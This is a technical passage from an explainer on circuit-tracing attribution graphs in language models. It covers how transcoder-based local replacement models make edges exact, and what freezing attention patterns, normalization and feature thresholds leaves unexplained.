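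Here *I* is the identity matrix, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix, and α is the head's frozen attention weight for carrying information from one position to another.

For example, suppose the prompt has two tokens, each layer has one head, and the target is two layers above the source. If the source is on the first token and the target is on the second, there are four paths. The lower head can move the contribution to the second token, where it then either stays in the stream or passes through the upper head. Alternatively, the contribution can stay in the stream or pass through the lower head at the first token, and the upper head then moves it to the second. A real model has too many heads and positions for anyone to list the paths, but multiplying the matrices layer by layer adds them all up.

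The path formula omits normalization. Each head or feature reads a normalized copy of the stream, so every path is also multiplied by fixed scaling factors. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate each factor by comparing the length of the vector before and after normalization. In *DifFRACT*, which applies the method to image generation, the normalization step also subtracts the vector's mean. This subtraction is linear, so it can stay in the calculation, and only the denominator has to be frozen.

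Edges from embedding and error nodes use the same formula, except that the node's whole vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector. For an edge into an output node, the token's unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average of all unembedding vectors, so the edges account for the difference between the token's logit and the average logit. This doesn't affect the model's probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits.

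### One backward pass for each target

The formula also shows why a single backward pass yields all the edges into a target. The product $\text{enc}_t^{\top} J_\ell$ depends only on the source's layer and position, so all sources at the same layer and position share it. Backpropagating from the target's preactivation gives this product as a gradient. Each edge then requires only a dot product between that gradient and the vector the source wrote.

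*DifFRACT* doesn't run the transcoders during the backward pass. Its program returns the recorded output of each original MLP as a constant, and uses the stored activations and decoder vectors only for the final dot products.

### A small graph with its sums

The graph below is small enough to check by hand. It has one embedding node *e*, three features A, B and C, two error nodes R1 and R2, and one logit. There are no biases.

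| Target | Incoming edges | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 from *e* | 2 | activation 2 |
| B | 1 from *e* | 1 | activation 1 |
| C | 3 from A, −1 from B, 1 from R1 | 3 | above its threshold of 2, so activation 3 |
| Logit | 2 from C, 1 from A, 1 from R2 | 4 | logit 4 |

Each edge from a feature equals the feature's activation times a fixed weight. A has activation 2 and its edge to C is 3, so the weight is 1.5. The weight from B to C is −1, and the weights into the logit are ⅔ from C and ½ from A. C's activation is 3, not 1, because JumpReLU compares the preactivation with the threshold but doesn't subtract the threshold.

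The contributions also sum to the logit if we trace it back past C. C passes on ⅔ of its input, so its contribution of 2 consists of 2 from A, −⅔ from B and ⅔ from R1. The direct edges from A and R2 add 1 each, so the logit is 3 − ⅔ + ⅔ + 1 = 4. All the input to A and B came from *e*, so *e* accounts for 2⅓ of the total and the error nodes account for the remaining 1⅔.

The sums are exact because the graph includes the error nodes. Without them, C's edges would add up to 2 and the logit's to 3. Dunefsky and colleagues state that edges in their own graphs add up in the same way if the transcoders make no errors, and they suggest adding error nodes to account for real transcoders' errors.

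### Gradient-times-input on a function made linear

With attention and normalization frozen, the target's preactivation $h_t$ is an affine function of the source activations, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s w_{s\to t}\,a_s$$

Embedding and error nodes count as sources with an activation of 1. The derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $a_s$ is $w_{s\to t}$, so gradient-times-input gives exactly the edge weight. Dunefsky and colleagues note in a footnote that their method of tracing contributions backward computes the same quantity. Setting every source to zero leaves $b_t$, so the edges satisfy completeness by construction, meaning that they sum to the difference between the preactivation and its value at a baseline of zero.

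Gradient-times-input failed on the saturating function because the slope at the input differed from the slope between the baseline and the input. An affine function has the same slope everywhere, so integrated gradients would give the same edge weights as gradient-times-input. The edges also satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n*. For example, removing A and R1 from C's inputs while B stays at 1 lowers C's preactivation by the sum of their edge weights, 3 + 1 = 4, from 3 to −1.

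This agreement between methods supports the claim by Ameisen and colleagues that linearity makes attribution a "well-defined, principled operation". For the minimum of two inputs, several reasonable methods gave different complete allocations because the effect of raising one input depended on the value of the other. In an affine function, each source has the same effect regardless of the others' values, so there is no joint effect to divide by convention. Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention patterns as a standard way to divide the explanation, first explaining what the model does given where it attends, and then separately why it attends there.

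Dunefsky and colleagues use gradient-times-input to show why circuits built from sparse autoencoders describe connections on one prompt only. If *z* is an SAE feature before an MLP with output *y*, and *z'* is a feature after it, then gradient-times-input gives

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor is the MLP's derivative, which changes with the input. Transcoders remove this factor, so the weight $w_{s\to t}$ depends on the prompt only through normalization and attention patterns.

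The attribution is well defined only for a given choice of sources and baseline. Zero is a natural baseline for a feature, since most features are inactive most of the time, but it is less natural for an embedding, because no token has an embedding of zero. A different transcoder would provide different sources, and the edges would divide the same total differently.

### Preactivations and constants

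The edges into a node sum to its preactivation, not its activation, as Ameisen and colleagues specify in a note. For an active JumpReLU feature the two are equal, which is why C's activation of 3 equals the sum of its incoming edges. For an inactive feature, the activation is zero whatever the edges add up to, but according to *DifFRACT*, the decomposition still shows what kept the preactivation low.

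Additivity before the threshold also limits what a feature can compute in a single step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature meant to respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its preactivation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

If attention and normalization are the same for all four sums, and the feature is active on both sums on the left, then at least one preactivation on the right must also exceed the threshold, so the feature also responds to a sum that isn't 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "lookup table" features, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes features for sums ending in 5. In a graph with exact linear edges, all such nonlinear computation has to happen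 inside the nodes.

The constant $b_t$ is the part of the preactivation that no edge explains. Ameisen and colleagues write their transcoder equations without biases, so their sum has no constant term. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for the Qwen-3 models have biases in both the encoder and the decoder, and some transformers have them in their attention and normalization layers as well. *DifFRACT* collects all of these in a single number for each target, the effective bias:

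$$b_t^{\text{eff}} = b_{\text{enc},t} + \sum_{c}\sum_{\ell<\ell_t} \text{enc}_t^{\top} J_{\ell,c}\, b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} + \beta_{\text{attn}} + \beta_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term is the target's own encoder bias. The second is what the decoder biases of all earlier layers contribute, at every position *c*, after traveling to the target along the same paths as the features' outputs. The term $\beta_{\text{attn}}$ does the same for constants that attention layers add to the stream, and $\beta_{\text{norm}}$ covers constants that enter with the normalization step just before the target reads. (This is a simplified form for a language model. The version for image generation also has terms for the current denoising step and for rounding in the attention calculation.) The exact statement is then

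$$h_t - b_t^{\text{eff}} = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

and it holds before anyone drops small edges or prunes the graph.

How much the constants matter depends partly on the type of transcoder. Suppose C were a ReLU feature with an encoder bias of −2 instead of a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2. The edges would still add up to 3, but the preactivation and the activation would both be 1. The edge total would exceed the activation by 2, just as gradient-times-input gave too large a total for $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$.

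Researchers can also choose where to record the constants. Dunefsky and colleagues treat bias vectors as nodes without inputs, so the constants appear in the graph. *DifFRACT* points out that decoder biases could equally well be included in the error nodes, but keeps them separate so that the error nodes contain only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edges sum exactly to the node's input under any of these choices, but the choice affects how much the graph appears to leave unexplained.

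### From exact sums to an explanation

Exact sums invite the following argument:

1. On this prompt, the local replacement model has the same activations and logits as the original model.
2. In the local replacement model, the edges into each node add up to its input, once constants are set aside.
3. Therefore, the edges describe how the original model computed its output.

Both premises are true. The match in the first premise is exact up to rounding. *DifFRACT* checked this by running its local replacement model in place of the original at one of the four steps of image generation. Over 512 prompts, the final outputs had an average cosine similarity to the original's of 0.985 when the first step was replaced and 1.000 when the last was. *DifFRACT* attributes the gap to small rounding differences that the later steps amplify. The second premise follows from algebra.

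An exact sum doesn't show that a graph correctly explains C's activity, because the sum would be exact with any transcoder, however bad. Suppose A, B and R1 all belong to the same layer, and that layer gets a newly trained transcoder. The new features might contribute 5 and −4 to C, and the error node 2. The total is still 3, because it depends on the original MLP's output and what C's encoder reads, which haven't changed. The two graphs are equally exact but attribute C's activity to different sources.

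Explaining that the token *e* activated C through A also implies that C would have received less from A if A had received less from *e*. Suppose the original MLP behaves like the saturating function and writes the same vector whether the input from *e* is 1 or 2. On the given prompt, the graph correctly records that *e* sends 2 to A and A sends 3 to C. If the input from *e* falls to 1 and A stays above its threshold, A's contribution to C halves in the local replacement model but stays at 3 in the original model.

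Ameisen and colleagues' own comparison with a Taylor approximation helps to locate the gap. A first-order Taylor approximation of an MLP around the recorded input $x_0$ is

$$\text{MLP}(x_0) + \text{MLP}'(x_0)\,(x - x_0)$$

whereas the local replacement model computes

$$\text{MLP}(x_0) + \big[\text{TC}(x) - \text{TC}(x_0)\big]$$

The Taylor approximation and the local replacement model both equal the MLP's output at $x_0$. The Taylor approximation also has the MLP's slope there, so it is accurate for small enough changes. The local replacement model has the transcoder's slope, which its construction doesn't force to match the MLP's, so it can be wrong about even the smallest change. Comparing it to a Taylor approximation therefore makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

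The argument also depends on mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the original model responds to changes in its internal state as the local replacement model does. The extent to which this holds has to be tested. There is some reason to expect it, because a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output well on many similar inputs will often have a similar slope to the MLP's. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on broad data and matching every layer's output will also help. Hanna and Ameisen call their edge values exact only "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators", and they also test their main findings by changing features in the original models.

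Such tests have to cover more than single edges. The path from A's decoder vector to C's encoder vector runs through the original model's weights, so if a researcher subtracts A's vector from the original model's residual stream with attention patterns frozen, C's input falls by nearly the predicted amount almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges for this reason. It is more informative to check whether the change in C then affects later features and the output as the graph predicts, because those effects pass through the original MLPs.

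## What is lost when attention patterns and normalization are held fixed

The local replacement model is linear between features only because it treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. The original model computes both from the residual stream, so its features influence them, but a graph has no edges for that influence. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this for attention patterns. Two small calculations show that the omission can be large without changing the sums.

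### The product rule for an attention head

An attention head's output at one token position is $o = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$, where the values $v_k$ are the information that the head moves and the weights $\alpha_k$ are its attention pattern. By the product rule, a small change in the output has two parts:

$$do = \sum_k \alpha_k\,dv_k + \sum_k v_k\,d\alpha_k$$

Freezing the pattern keeps the first sum and sets the second to zero.

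The head gets its weights by applying the softmax function to a list of scores $s_k$, one per position. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Its derivative turns the second sum into

$$\sum_k v_k\,d\alpha_k = \sum_k \alpha_k\,(v_k - o)\,ds_k$$

Raising a position's attention score changes the head's output to the extent that the head already attends there and the value there differs from the head's current output. If all the attended positions hold the same value, freezing the attention pattern loses nothing. It also loses nothing if the head always attends to, say, the previous token, because then no feature affects the scores.

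Holding attention patterns fixed can omit a large part of a feature's effect. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 4 and 0, and a feature's activation *x* raises the score of the first. The weight on the first position is $\sigma(2x)$, where σ is the sigmoid function (softmax with two options). At $x = 1$, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 3.52. If *x* falls to 0, the head attends to both positions equally and the output falls to 2.00, a drop of 1.52, or 43%.

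With attention frozen, the output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. The graph assigns 3.52 to the value 4 and nothing to *x*, and the edges sum exactly to the output.

| | Share of the value 4 | Share of *x* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, attention frozen | 3.52 | 0 | 3.52 |
| Gradient-times-input, attention not frozen | 3.52 | 0.84 | 4.36 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.87 | 0.66 | 3.52 |
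| Actual drop when only this source is set to zero | 3.52 | 1.52 | – |

(Figures are rounded, so the shares for integrated gradients appear to miss the total by 0.01.)

Researchers can't unfreeze the pattern and keep the rest of the method, as the second row shows. Gradient-times-input then gives *x* a share, but the total exceeds the output by 0.84. Integrated gradients restores the total by taking some of the credit from the value. No complete method could match both figures in the last row, because they add up to more than the output. Much of the output depends on both the value and the weight, because the two are multiplied. A method has to divide that part by convention or, as frozen attention does, give all of it to the value.

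Unfreezing attention also brings back saturation, so the more strongly a feature has directed a head's attention, the more its gradient understates its effect. At $x = 3$, the head attends almost entirely to the first position and the output is 3.99. Gradient-times-input attributes only 0.06 to $x$, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by 1.99.

### The product rule for a normalization layer

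A normalization step with two inputs is

$$y = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the denominator is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradients are 0.128 for $x_1$ and −0.096 for $x_2$, so gradient-times-input attributes 0.384 to $x_1$ and −0.384 to $x_2$, which add up to zero instead of 0.6.

Other inputs would also give zero, because scaling both inputs by the same positive factor scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the output unchanged. Gradient-times-input extrapolates the effect of shrinking all inputs in proportion. It correctly finds no effect, so it can't account for the output. With integrated gradients, the gradient grows without limit near the start of the path from zero to the input, and so does each input's share. Real models add a small constant inside the square root, which keeps the shares finite but makes them depend on the size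 of that constant.

With the denominator frozen at 5, the output is $x_1/5$. The attribution is then 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and these shares add up to the full output. But $x_2$ actually lowers the output by 0.4, since *y* would be 1 without it. In both examples, freezing restores completeness by ignoring a real dependence.

In a language model, the normalization denominator usually depends much less on any single feature than in this example, because the stream has many contributors. Suppose a feature writes a vector at right angles to the rest of the stream, with a tenth of the stream's total length. Removing it shortens the stream by 0.5%, so everything else grows by about 0.5% after normalization. If the vector has half the stream's length, the growth is 15%. Freezing the denominator therefore introduces little error for most single features, but a large error for the few that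 dominate the stream or for a large group of features removed together. A change in the denominator also scales every other contribution by the same factor, whereas a change in attention can replace one piece of information with another.

### The same choice in relevance propagation

Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation had met both problems before circuit tracing existed. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient-times-input violates conservation in transformers and traced the violation to attention heads and layer normalization. For normalization they derived how much of the relevance survives. If Var is the variance of the layer's inputs and ε is the constant under the square root, the shares of the inputs add up to

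$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}} \sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through.

Their remedy was to treat the attention weights and the normalization denominator as constants during the backward pass. A programmer can detach both from the graph that the software uses to compute gradients, then apply gradient-times-input as usual. Hanna and Ameisen use the same detach operation to build their local replacement models. Circuit tracing adds transcoders to this older method.

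Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected to giving the attention weights no relevance. Their method, *AttnLRP*, propagates relevance through the softmax as well. It needs two rules for this:

- Where the head multiplies a weight by a value, each factor receives half of the product's relevance.
- The softmax is replaced by its first-order Taylor expansion, so that score *i* receives $s_i\big(R_i - \alpha_i \sum_k R_k\big)$, where $R_k$ is the relevance of weight *k*.

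For the example head at $x = 1$, the first rule assigns 1.76 to the value and 1.76 to the weight. The second passes 0.42 of the weight's relevance on to *x* and assigns the other 1.34 to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which reflects the weight of ½ that the head would give the first position even if *x* were zero. The 1.76 that *x* receives through the value and the 0.42 it receives through the weight are each exactly half of what unfrozen gradient-times-input gives. *AttnLRP* thus includes the effect of *x* on the weight, but the network doesn't dictate the even split, and the relevance assigned to *x* totals 2.18 for an output of 3.52. For normalization layers, Achtibat and colleagues also treat the denominator as a constant.

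Achtibat and colleagues found *AttnLRP* more faithful than the rule with frozen attention in tests that remove inputs in order of their attributed importance. These tests measure how well a method ranks inputs. They don't check whether the attributions add up, and they don't show which intermediate steps carried an input's effect.

Relevance patching, or *RelP*, by Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) provides a more direct comparison with interventions. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation on another prompt, and measure how the output changes. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each activation's difference by its gradient. *RelP* replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation,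 which are computed with the normalization denominator held fixed.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and *RelP* with real activation patching on a task in which a model must identify which of two people received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for *RelP*. A method that leaves out part of the derivative can therefore predict an intervention's effect far better than the exact derivative does. One plausible reason is that the two prompts in such an experiment have nearly the same length and structure, so the size of the residual stream hardly differs between them, and treating the normalization denominator as constant is a good approximation.

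The correlation between *RelP*'s estimates and the effects of patching MLP outputs supports freezing normalization more than freezing attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either. *RelP* also changes how relevance passes through activation functions, using the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Because correlation ignores scale, it would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true effect. Patching MLP outputs also provides little evidence about cases where what matters is why a head attended to a particular position.

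### Graphs that omit the deciding step

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation. They also found many prompts where attention was the crux, and they describe their graphs for those prompts as "essentially useless".

A simple example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came after it. Earlier research explained how small models with two attention layers do this. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a head in the next layer uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies the name forward.

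The attribution graph for Haiku has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges correctly show how the name passes through the attention head. The match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" happens in the attention scores, and the graph has no edge for it. If the second sentence had ended in "Uncle", the name would still have been available at the same position, and only the attention pattern would have determined whether the model copied it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward here, since older methods could explain the match.

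A reader can guess the missing step in induction, but the gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered three options, (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)" and to a direct path from the token "B". It doesn't show the main step, which is how Haiku determined that 1945 was right.

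The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features affect the answer. The researchers guessed that the final position attends to an option with such a feature and copies its letter, but they called much of this conjecture because they could not test it with the graphs.

Both graphs satisfy completeness. Apart from error nodes, features that carry the letter B account for all of the input to the "B" logit. A wrong answer would have produced an equally complete graph, with features for "A" or "C" in the same role. So a graph can correctly attribute an entire logit to its sources and still not show why the model chose one answer over another.

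For the same reason, the graph alone doesn't show whether a token with weak edges, like "National" in the acronym example, had no effect or affected the output by directing attention.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attribution, a method for explaining the attention patterns themselves, four months after *Circuit Tracing*.

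It uses the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of two residual streams: that of the position doing the attending (the query side) and that of the position it might attend to (the key side). If sparse autoencoders have split both streams into features, the score splits too. With $a_i$ and $u_i$ for the activations and vectors of the query-side features, $a'_j$ and $u'_j$ for those on the key side, *b* for a bias and *e* for the part that the autoencoder missed,

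$$s = \Big(\sum_i a_i u_i + b + e\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a'_j u'_j + b' + e'\Big)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, $a_i a'_j\, u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u'_j$, along with terms that involve a bias or an error. The terms add up to the score, so QK attributions are complete too. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

Assigning contributions to feature pairs avoids the arbitrary choice in the example head and in *AttnLRP*. If a score is high because a query feature and a key feature match, both are necessary, and the credit doesn't have to be divided between them. But the list of contributions is much longer. With a hundred active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

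Completeness also applies only to the attention score, which is the sum of the terms. The output depends on the attention pattern, where each position's weight depends on the scores at all positions. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 7 and 5. A pair of features that adds 5 to the score of every position would therefore rank first at each one but have no effect on where the head attends. To explain why a head attends to one position rather than another, a researcher has to compare attributions across positions and look for the terms that differ, including negative terms that lower the scores of the alternatives. Kamath and colleagues compute the attributions at all positions but have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory terms. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between tokens through rotary position embeddings, and this information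 isn't in the residual stream.

### Which heads carried an edge

Explaining every head's attention would be of little use without knowing which heads matter for a given edge. Those heads are hard to identify because the number of paths behind an edge grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a contribution that stays at its token position can pass through any one of the 16 heads or none at each layer. Those 17 options per layer make about two trillion paths across ten layers.

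Kamath and colleagues therefore put features between all the layers, so that no path can pass through more than one head in a row. They tried three ways to do this:

- Multi-token transcoders replace an attention layer with features that can read at one position and write at another. Each of these features moves between positions by its own mixture of the original heads' patterns.
- Sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs add nodes after each attention layer, alongside the usual transcoder features.
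- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream provide all the nodes, and edges run only between adjacent layers.

The first two accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they adopted the residual-stream autoencoders. The part of an edge that attention carries is then a sum over the heads of one layer:

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

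Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors, $O_h V_h$ is the linear map that head *h* applies, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the head's attention weight between the two features' positions. Each head's term is its loading on the edge. A researcher finds the heads with high loadings and then looks up their QK attributions.

This solution gives up the linearity that transcoders provided. Without transcoders, each edge again includes the original MLP's derivative, which changes from prompt to prompt. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that these attributions will be hard to interpret or valid only very close to the given input. The method therefore explains attention better than the original graphs do, but it explains the MLPs less well.

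The attention pattern also remains a constant in the edge formula. QK attributions provide information about $\alpha_h$ that a researcher consults separately. They list the feature that directed a head's attention but assign it no share of the target's input, so in the example head, *x* would still receive nothing from the edge sum.

### Revisiting the failed cases

Kamath and colleagues used the new method on the prompts where the original graphs had failed. For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carries the name to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores come from two kinds of matches, one that favors any name and one that favors names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' attention scores, so the information the heads move stayed the same. Removing the features ended the induction,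 and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to. If so, a frozen graph misses another kind of dependence, because these substitute heads have no role on the original prompt and take over only when something changes.

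A different set of heads first copies "Aunt" forward to "Sally". They respond when "first name" features on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. This differs from the textbook account, in which such a head attends to the previous token whatever it is. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of token positions, which would presumably matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

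One attention score can have several independent causes, as an example with a longer name shows. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" and then "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match "the token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on the query side match the same kind of features on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

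For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry "B" to the final position attend to "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues steered the model by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthening them on A or C, and they report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism, which had earlier been a conjecture. How the model computes the "correct answer" features is still not fully clear. They seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide how that information travels between tokens.

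Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The "Yes" traces back to a feature for "plausible properties of things", and the "No" to one for "discordant statements". Both features get strong input from features on the word "banana". Those input features vary a little between the prompts, but the differences don't explain why the answers are opposite.

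"Concordance" heads carry the edge when the color fits, and "discordance" heads carry it when the color doesn't. A match between yellow and banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and red does the reverse. The graph correctly traces both answers back to "banana", but the comparison that decided between them took place in the attention scores, which the graph holds fixed. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature, only where these heads compute their queries, flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same two groups of heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". There was no clear sign that the model first works out the sum and then compares it with the answer offered.

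These are case studies on one model, selected because attention seemed important. They show that the frozen patterns sometimes contain the crucial step and that QK attributions can find it, but they don't show how often this happens. Kamath and colleagues also label each head by what it does on the prompt being studied, and expect it to have other roles elsewhere.

That last difficulty calls for evidence from many prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining single heads as researchers already examine features, by looking at their behavior across a wide range of text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a few low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys have to align for a score to be high, rather than listing thousands of pairs. It finds such subspaces in large language models for semantic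 categories and for binding, the association of an item with its attributes.

### Replacing the attention layers

The model's original attention heads may also be the wrong units for an explanation. A head can perform several unrelated functions, just as a neuron can respond to many unrelated concepts, and one function can be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues warned that this "attention superposition" could make the scores of single heads misleading. They had used a sparse substitute for MLPs, and the same approach might work for attention.

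OpenMOSS, an interpretability group at Fudan University, introduced such a substitute in April 2025. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction, so its output is a number times a fixed vector, like a transcoder feature's. According to the release notes for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software library, Lorsa extracts tens of thousands of attention units from a language model.

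In *Bridging the Attention Gap* (February 2026), the same group combined Lorsa with transcoders to build a complete replacement model, in which sparse units replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. When Lindsey and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had yet reproduced an attention extension on open models. By April 2026, users of the Neuronpedia website could generate attribution graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Tools that use only transcoders already handle much larger models.

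The new graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads. For each node, a panel lists the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes these lists as explaining why a Lorsa feature attends from one position to another. The site's example is the familiar prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

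A Lorsa head writes only one direction, so its contribution is easier to describe. Lorsa nodes also break up long attention paths without putting the original MLPs back between features. Kamath and colleagues had wanted both advantages but had abandoned their own attention replacements because of accumulated error. A complete replacement model faces the same risk, since whatever its attention units miss has to go into error nodes.

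The product rule also applies to Lorsa, because each sparse head still multiplies a value by an attention weight that depends on other features. Its edges are linear and additive only if the weights are held constant, so the explanation of the weights has to come from a separate list, as with the original heads.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) changes the model rather than the explanation, by further training a finished model with an incentive to attend to fewer tokens. In graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, the retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary version to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes it more realistic to inspect every attention score that matters. But the graphs describe the retrained model, so they are evidence about the original only to the extent that the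 extra training preserved its mechanisms.

Most circuit tracing still freezes attention patterns and leaves them unexplained, as Hanna and Ameisen did in April 2026 and *DifFRACT* did in June. Researchers have studied normalization even less. Kamath and colleagues linearize it before they decompose an attention score, so neither their account of attention nor the graph's edges include a feature's effect on the residual stream's norm.

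## Feature thresholds, suppressed features and cancelling inputs

With attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold that each feature applies to its preactivation. An edge ends just before the threshold, so it is exact. A path of two or more edges passes through at least one feature, and its prediction depends on whether that feature stays active.

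### When a feature switches off

In the small graph used earlier, A has an activation of 2 and contributes 3 to C. B contributes −1 and the error node R1 contributes 1, so C's preactivation is 3, above its threshold of 2. The logit of 4 consists of 2 from C, 1 directly from A and 1 from the error node R2.

Suppose A's activation falls by half. The edge from A to C correctly predicts that C's preactivation will fall to 1.5. If C's contribution to the logit fell in proportion, it would be 1. Adding 0.5 from A and 1 from R2 would give a logit of 2.5. But C's preactivation is now below its threshold, so C switches off, and A and R2 alone give a logit of 1.5.

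| A's activation | C's preactivation | C's activation | Logit predicted from the edges | Actual logit in the local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction holds until A falls to about 1.33, where C's preactivation reaches the threshold. It is right again when A is 0, but only because B and R1 cancel, leaving C's preactivation at exactly 0. *DifFRACT* states the general condition that the local replacement model is affine only while the set of active features stays the same. The error doesn't depend on how well the transcoders imitate the original model, because the graph's prediction is wrong even for the local replacement model it describes.

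The error resembles saturation, where a gradient of zero hid the effect of a larger change. Suppose A's activation is only 1 on some prompt. C is inactive there, and the logit of 1.5 is exactly the sum of two edges, 0.5 from A and 1 from R2. Based on these edges, doubling A should raise the logit by 0.5, but it would raise it by 2.5 because C would switch on. Conversely, an active feature close to its threshold can switch off, as in the table, and make the output fall further than its slope predicts. The change is abrupt with JumpReLU because C's activation drops from 2 to 0 all at once, whereas a ReLU feature would fade to zero gradually.

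### Features that matter because they are off

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features. This keeps the graph manageable, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the assumption that only active features are involved in producing the response. An inactive feature may also matter if it would have changed the answer had other features not suppressed it.

If the graph includes a node for such a feature, its incoming edges show what kept its preactivation low, but its outgoing edges are all zero because its activation is zero. The features that suppressed it are also easy to miss, because the graph normally lacks the node that their negative edges would lead to. If they have no other effect on that prompt, they appear irrelevant and pruning removes them.

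*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in image models. It observes that standard interpretability tools don't suit inhibition, because raising an active feature's preactivation changes its ReLU output, but further lowering an inactive feature's preactivation doesn't. The paper instead studies images that excite and inhibit the same feature at the same time, and splits each image into an exciting and an inhibiting part.

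Another option is to ignore individual prompts and look at the weights between features. For the direct route through the residual stream, this "virtual weight" is the same on every prompt, so it exists whether or not the features are active. However, many large virtual weights connect features that never fire together and probably reflect accidental overlap between their vectors. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from source *i* to target *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

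$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

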